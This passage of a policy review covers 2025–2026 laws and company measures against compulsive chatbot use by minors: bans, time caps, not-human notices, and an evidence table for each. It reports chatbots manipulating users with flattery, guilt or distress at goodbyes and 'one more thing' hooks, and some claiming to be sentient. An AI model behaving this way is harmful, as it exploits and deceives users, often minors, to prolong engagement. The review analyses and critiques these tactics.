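### Rules on what a chatbot may write

By contrast, a law that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 sets no time limit but bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors from January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Companies risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

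The banned features include flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not present itself as a real or fictional character that is human or has human emotions. A literal reading would stop a chatbot from playing Sherlock Holmes for a 15-year-old. Roleplay was the largest category in the Reddit posts about addictive use that Shen and colleagues studied, so this provision could affect heavy use more than any reminder, but it would also end a lot of harmless storytelling.

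New York also bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal life that they learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If a girl mentioned an eating disorder on Monday and asked for a diet plan on Tuesday, the chatbot would have to answer as if it did not know. California avoids this problem by allowing chatbots to use information necessary for a child's safety.

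One clause addresses engagement directly by banning replies that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company may still train its chatbot on an engagement objective, as long as that objective does not override safety. To prove a violation, the state's lawyers would probably need internal test results of a kind few companies publish.

Jim Steyer, who heads the watchdog Common Sense Media, told Levy that this was the strongest law of its kind in the country. Gluck told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a prosecutor could call a tutoring chatbot's encouragement after a correct answer flattery.

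Oregon and Washington chose narrower bans, also in force from January 2027. Oregon requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from giving minors "variable rewards or affirmations" to maximize engagement. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbots from simulating distress or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to leave. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise meant to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, and purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going.

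These bans on emotional goodbyes target the claim that leaving hurts the chatbot, which delayed people least of the five tactics De Freitas and colleagues tested. The hint about "one more thing" delayed people most, but Oregon's ban on arousing guilt or sympathy does not clearly cover it. Washington and California also forbid chatbots to discourage minors from taking breaks, and that rule might cover the hint.

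Colorado's law prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, as Ambrose notes. A U.S. House bill, the *Conversational AI Services Act*, contains a similar ban for minors. Both closely follow the slot-machine theory and would still allow predictable rewards, such as a picture that a character unlocks after exactly 100 messages.

By September, twelve states had laws specifically on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Most also require reasonable measures to prevent manipulation of minors. Connecticut goes further and bars a company from offering a companion to minors at all if it can foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

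### China's rules on human-like AI

China's draft rules would apply to adults as well. The government published them in the last days of 2025 to address addiction and other psychological harm from companions and chatbots (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). A company would have to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up whenever it detected signs of excessive use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies would also have to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. That wording is broader than Oregon's and could cover a chatbot that simply ignores a goodbye.

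Five government departments issued China's final rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists anti-addiction measures and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the main requirements. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Work assistants and tools for education or research are exempt, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

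### What companies have done themselves

Character.AI went further than most laws require. In October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat time with a daily cap that started at two hours and was due to shrink. Teenagers can still use other features, such as creating stories with the characters.

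OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions as a question about whether it is a good time for a break, and users can dismiss them. In September, OpenAI added parental controls. A parent whose account is linked to their teenager's can turn off memory and set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Either of them can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

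Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI appears to have published results. Character.AI could report how many teenagers left, claimed to be adults or kept using the app in other ways. OpenAI could report how many people stop after a reminder and how many families set quiet hours. Uptake of optional parental controls was about 2 per cent on Snapchat, so ChatGPT's controls reach very few teenagers unless they are much more popular. Adam's Law would change that for the settings it covers, but it does not require a night-time block.

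### How strong the support is

The table rates each provision by how well the evidence supports its immediate aim, such as shorter sessions or better sleep. Almost no studies have measured whether restrictions reduce compulsive chatbot use.

| Provision | Where | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder after a long session | SB 243, Oregon, Chinese draft, ChatGPT | TikTok's prompt saved teenagers 1.5 minutes a day | Weak |
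| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All twelve state laws | No trial of its effect on chatbot use | None |
| One-hour session cap | Adam's Law | A small trial of a message at a limit that users set themselves | Weak |
| Two-hour daily cap | Adam's Law | Self-set caps reduced use, but young adults mostly ignored caps set by researchers | Mixed |
| No push notifications | Adam's Law | Messages increased engagement with Netflix, but silencing all alerts did not reduce phone use | Mixed |
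| Limits on memory | Adam's Law, New York | No trial | None |
| Night-time block | ChatGPT's quiet hours | British families reported better sleep, but South Korea's law hardly changed it | Mixed |
| Ban on unpredictable rewards | Oregon, Colorado | Research on animals and gambling | Weak |
| Ban on guilt or distress at a goodbye | Oregon, Washington | A randomized experiment with a companion chatbot | Strong |
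| Ban on flattery | New York, Washington, Adam's Law | People preferred flattering chatbots, but the extra appeal of warm ones mostly faded within a month | Mixed |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Character.AI | Adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely | Weak |

Only one rule has a strong rating, and its aim is modest. The experiment shows that chatbot messages using guilt or distress delay people who have said goodbye by about half a minute on average, so a ban on those messages should remove that delay if companies obey it. The experiment does not show that the ban would make people use the chatbot less over a month.

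The rating for the daily cap depends on who can override the cap. In the trials of social media caps, participants could ignore, snooze or extend the limit, but a teenager under Adam's Law cannot. The nearest precedent is China's limit on games. After it took effect, playing time on minors' own accounts fell steeply, though some children moved to adults' accounts. This suggests that a hard cap will reduce the time a company records for users it knows are minors, but it is much less certain how much it will reduce their total time with chatbots.

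### What changes when the product is a chatbot

Adam's Law makes no exception for homework on a general assistant, so a student who spends 90 minutes on a history essay has half an hour left for other uses that day. Parents can raise the limit, but the student could also spend the extra time on companionship, because both happen in the same app. Some parents will probably also forget to restore the limit afterwards, as happened in the British pilot.

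A company could try to count only social conversations toward a time limit. Language models can sort conversations by purpose fairly well, but a teenager could present a romance as a creative writing assignment. China's exemption for educational services avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on the type of service, though an assistant that offers both education and social conversation is still hard to classify.

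The findings on autoplay apply poorly to chatbots, because a chatbot already waits for the user after every reply. The closest equivalent to autoplay is ending a reply with an unnecessary question, which makes stopping feel a little rude. A trial could remove these questions and measure whether conversations get shorter. Good tutors also ask questions, so the researchers would have to check that removing them did not harm learning.

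Pauses before an app opens are more likely to work. People open a chatbot by tapping an icon, as they do Instagram, and often for the same reasons, such as boredom or a gap between tasks. A six-second pause would interrupt an absent-minded visit without taking away anything a student needs. None of the laws described here requires a pause, even though the evidence for pauses is better than the evidence for reminders.

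Users who reach a time cap could switch chatbots more easily than they could switch social networks. A teenager who leaves Instagram for another network loses contact with friends who stay behind, whereas any chatbot can help with an essay or start a new story. Some models also run on a home computer, where no company tracks time spent. But people who are attached to a particular character may not want a different one, as some teenagers in the Drexel study found. A cap may therefore reduce total use most among attached users, who would also find it most painful.

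Limits on memory could weaken that attachment but also make it easier to switch chatbots. A companion that forgets every conversation offers less than one that remembers a user's dog and last week's argument, but it also has no advantage over a rival the user has never tried. It is unclear whether the teenager would then spend less time with chatbots or just move between them, and the answer could differ between a lonely user and one who enjoys fiction.

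The most serious objection to hard limits is that they could cut off a person in crisis. Ambrose argues that chatbots are available at hours when a young person may have nobody else to talk to. A chatbot that stops at midnight might interrupt a plea for help, which an Instagram feed rarely does. Adam's Law requires companies to refer a child who may be suicidal to a crisis service, but it does not specify what happens if a time limit is reached during that conversation.

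A session cap could leave a distressed teenager alone, but letting the conversation continue may not be safer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and concern about this "chatbot drift" is one reason legislators want session caps.

A better-designed limit would reduce both risks. The app could warn the user ten minutes before time runs out, then close the ordinary chat but keep a direct connection to 988, the American crisis line. Adam's Law lists such a connection as one way to respond to an imminent threat of suicide. A limit is harder to design for a teenager who is miserable but in no immediate danger. Losing access to the chat might lead them to go to bed early or to spend several hours in distress, and no trial has compared the two outcomes.

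Most of the trials recruited adults or college students who volunteered, while the laws apply to all minors, including those who see no reason to cut down. The Danish trial of short pauses recruited 13- to 17-year-olds, but they too were volunteers.

### The dispute over "not a human" reminders

More legislatures have required a notice that a chatbot is not human than have set any time limit. In Washington, minors will see the notice at least every hour and adults every three hours, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The messages in California and Oregon also suggest taking a break, but Washington's does not.

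Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argued in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026 that reminding users that a chatbot is not human could do harm. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it is software, so they don't need to be told. For someone isolated, it may be painful to be reminded that their only source of support is not a person. The reminder also might not weaken the attachment, since some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them.

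Supporters of the notice can reply that not everyone knows a chatbot isn't human. Washington's legislators justified their law partly by the risk that chatbots blur the line between human and artificial interaction for minors. Ambrose, who opposes most mandatory labels, accepts that children are less able than adults to tell the real from the imaginary. Chatbots can add to the confusion by claiming to be sentient, as some did in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A company cannot easily tell which users are confused, so a notice to everyone may be the only way to reach them.

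Whether or not the notice changes how much people use a chatbot, they arguably have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing makes them sad. That right supports telling them clearly at the start and whenever they ask, but it gives much less support to repeating the message every hour to someone who has already acknowledged it.

Both sides lack direct evidence. Ambrose expects users to click through such notices as they do with cookie banners, in which case the reminders would do little good or harm. The worry about isolated users is more plausible for a notice that interrupts an intimate conversation than for a small label that stays at the top of the screen. In a simple trial, researchers could randomly assign lonely adults to one of these versions or to a single notice at the start, then compare their loneliness, their beliefs about the chatbot and how long they stay. Researchers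 should test the break message separately, because SB 243 combines it with the notice and any effect could come from either part.

### Testing the new laws

Differences between states will let researchers compare rules. From July 2027, California will have both time limits and restrictions on what chatbots write, while New York will have only the restrictions. If teenagers' use falls in California but not in New York that summer, the time limits are a likely reason. Researchers could also compare 17-year-olds in California with 18-year-olds, whom the limits should not affect if a company determines users' ages. Researchers in South Korea made a similar comparison between age groups that the shutdown law did and did not cover.

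Companies could spoil these comparisons by applying the strictest rules everywhere to keep their products simple. Researchers would also need records from several apps, since each company sees only its own users. Adam's Law will provide some information through independent audits, which must describe how a company tested whether its protective measures work. But the first audits are not due until 2029, the public will see only high-level summaries, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption could cover many of the smaller companion apps.

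Companies have a better chance to test the caps before the July 2027 deadline. A company that has to build them anyway could switch them on early for a randomly chosen half of its teenage users in California and wait until the deadline for the other half. With parents' consent, it could ask both groups about sleep, failed attempts to cut down and time spent with other chatbots.
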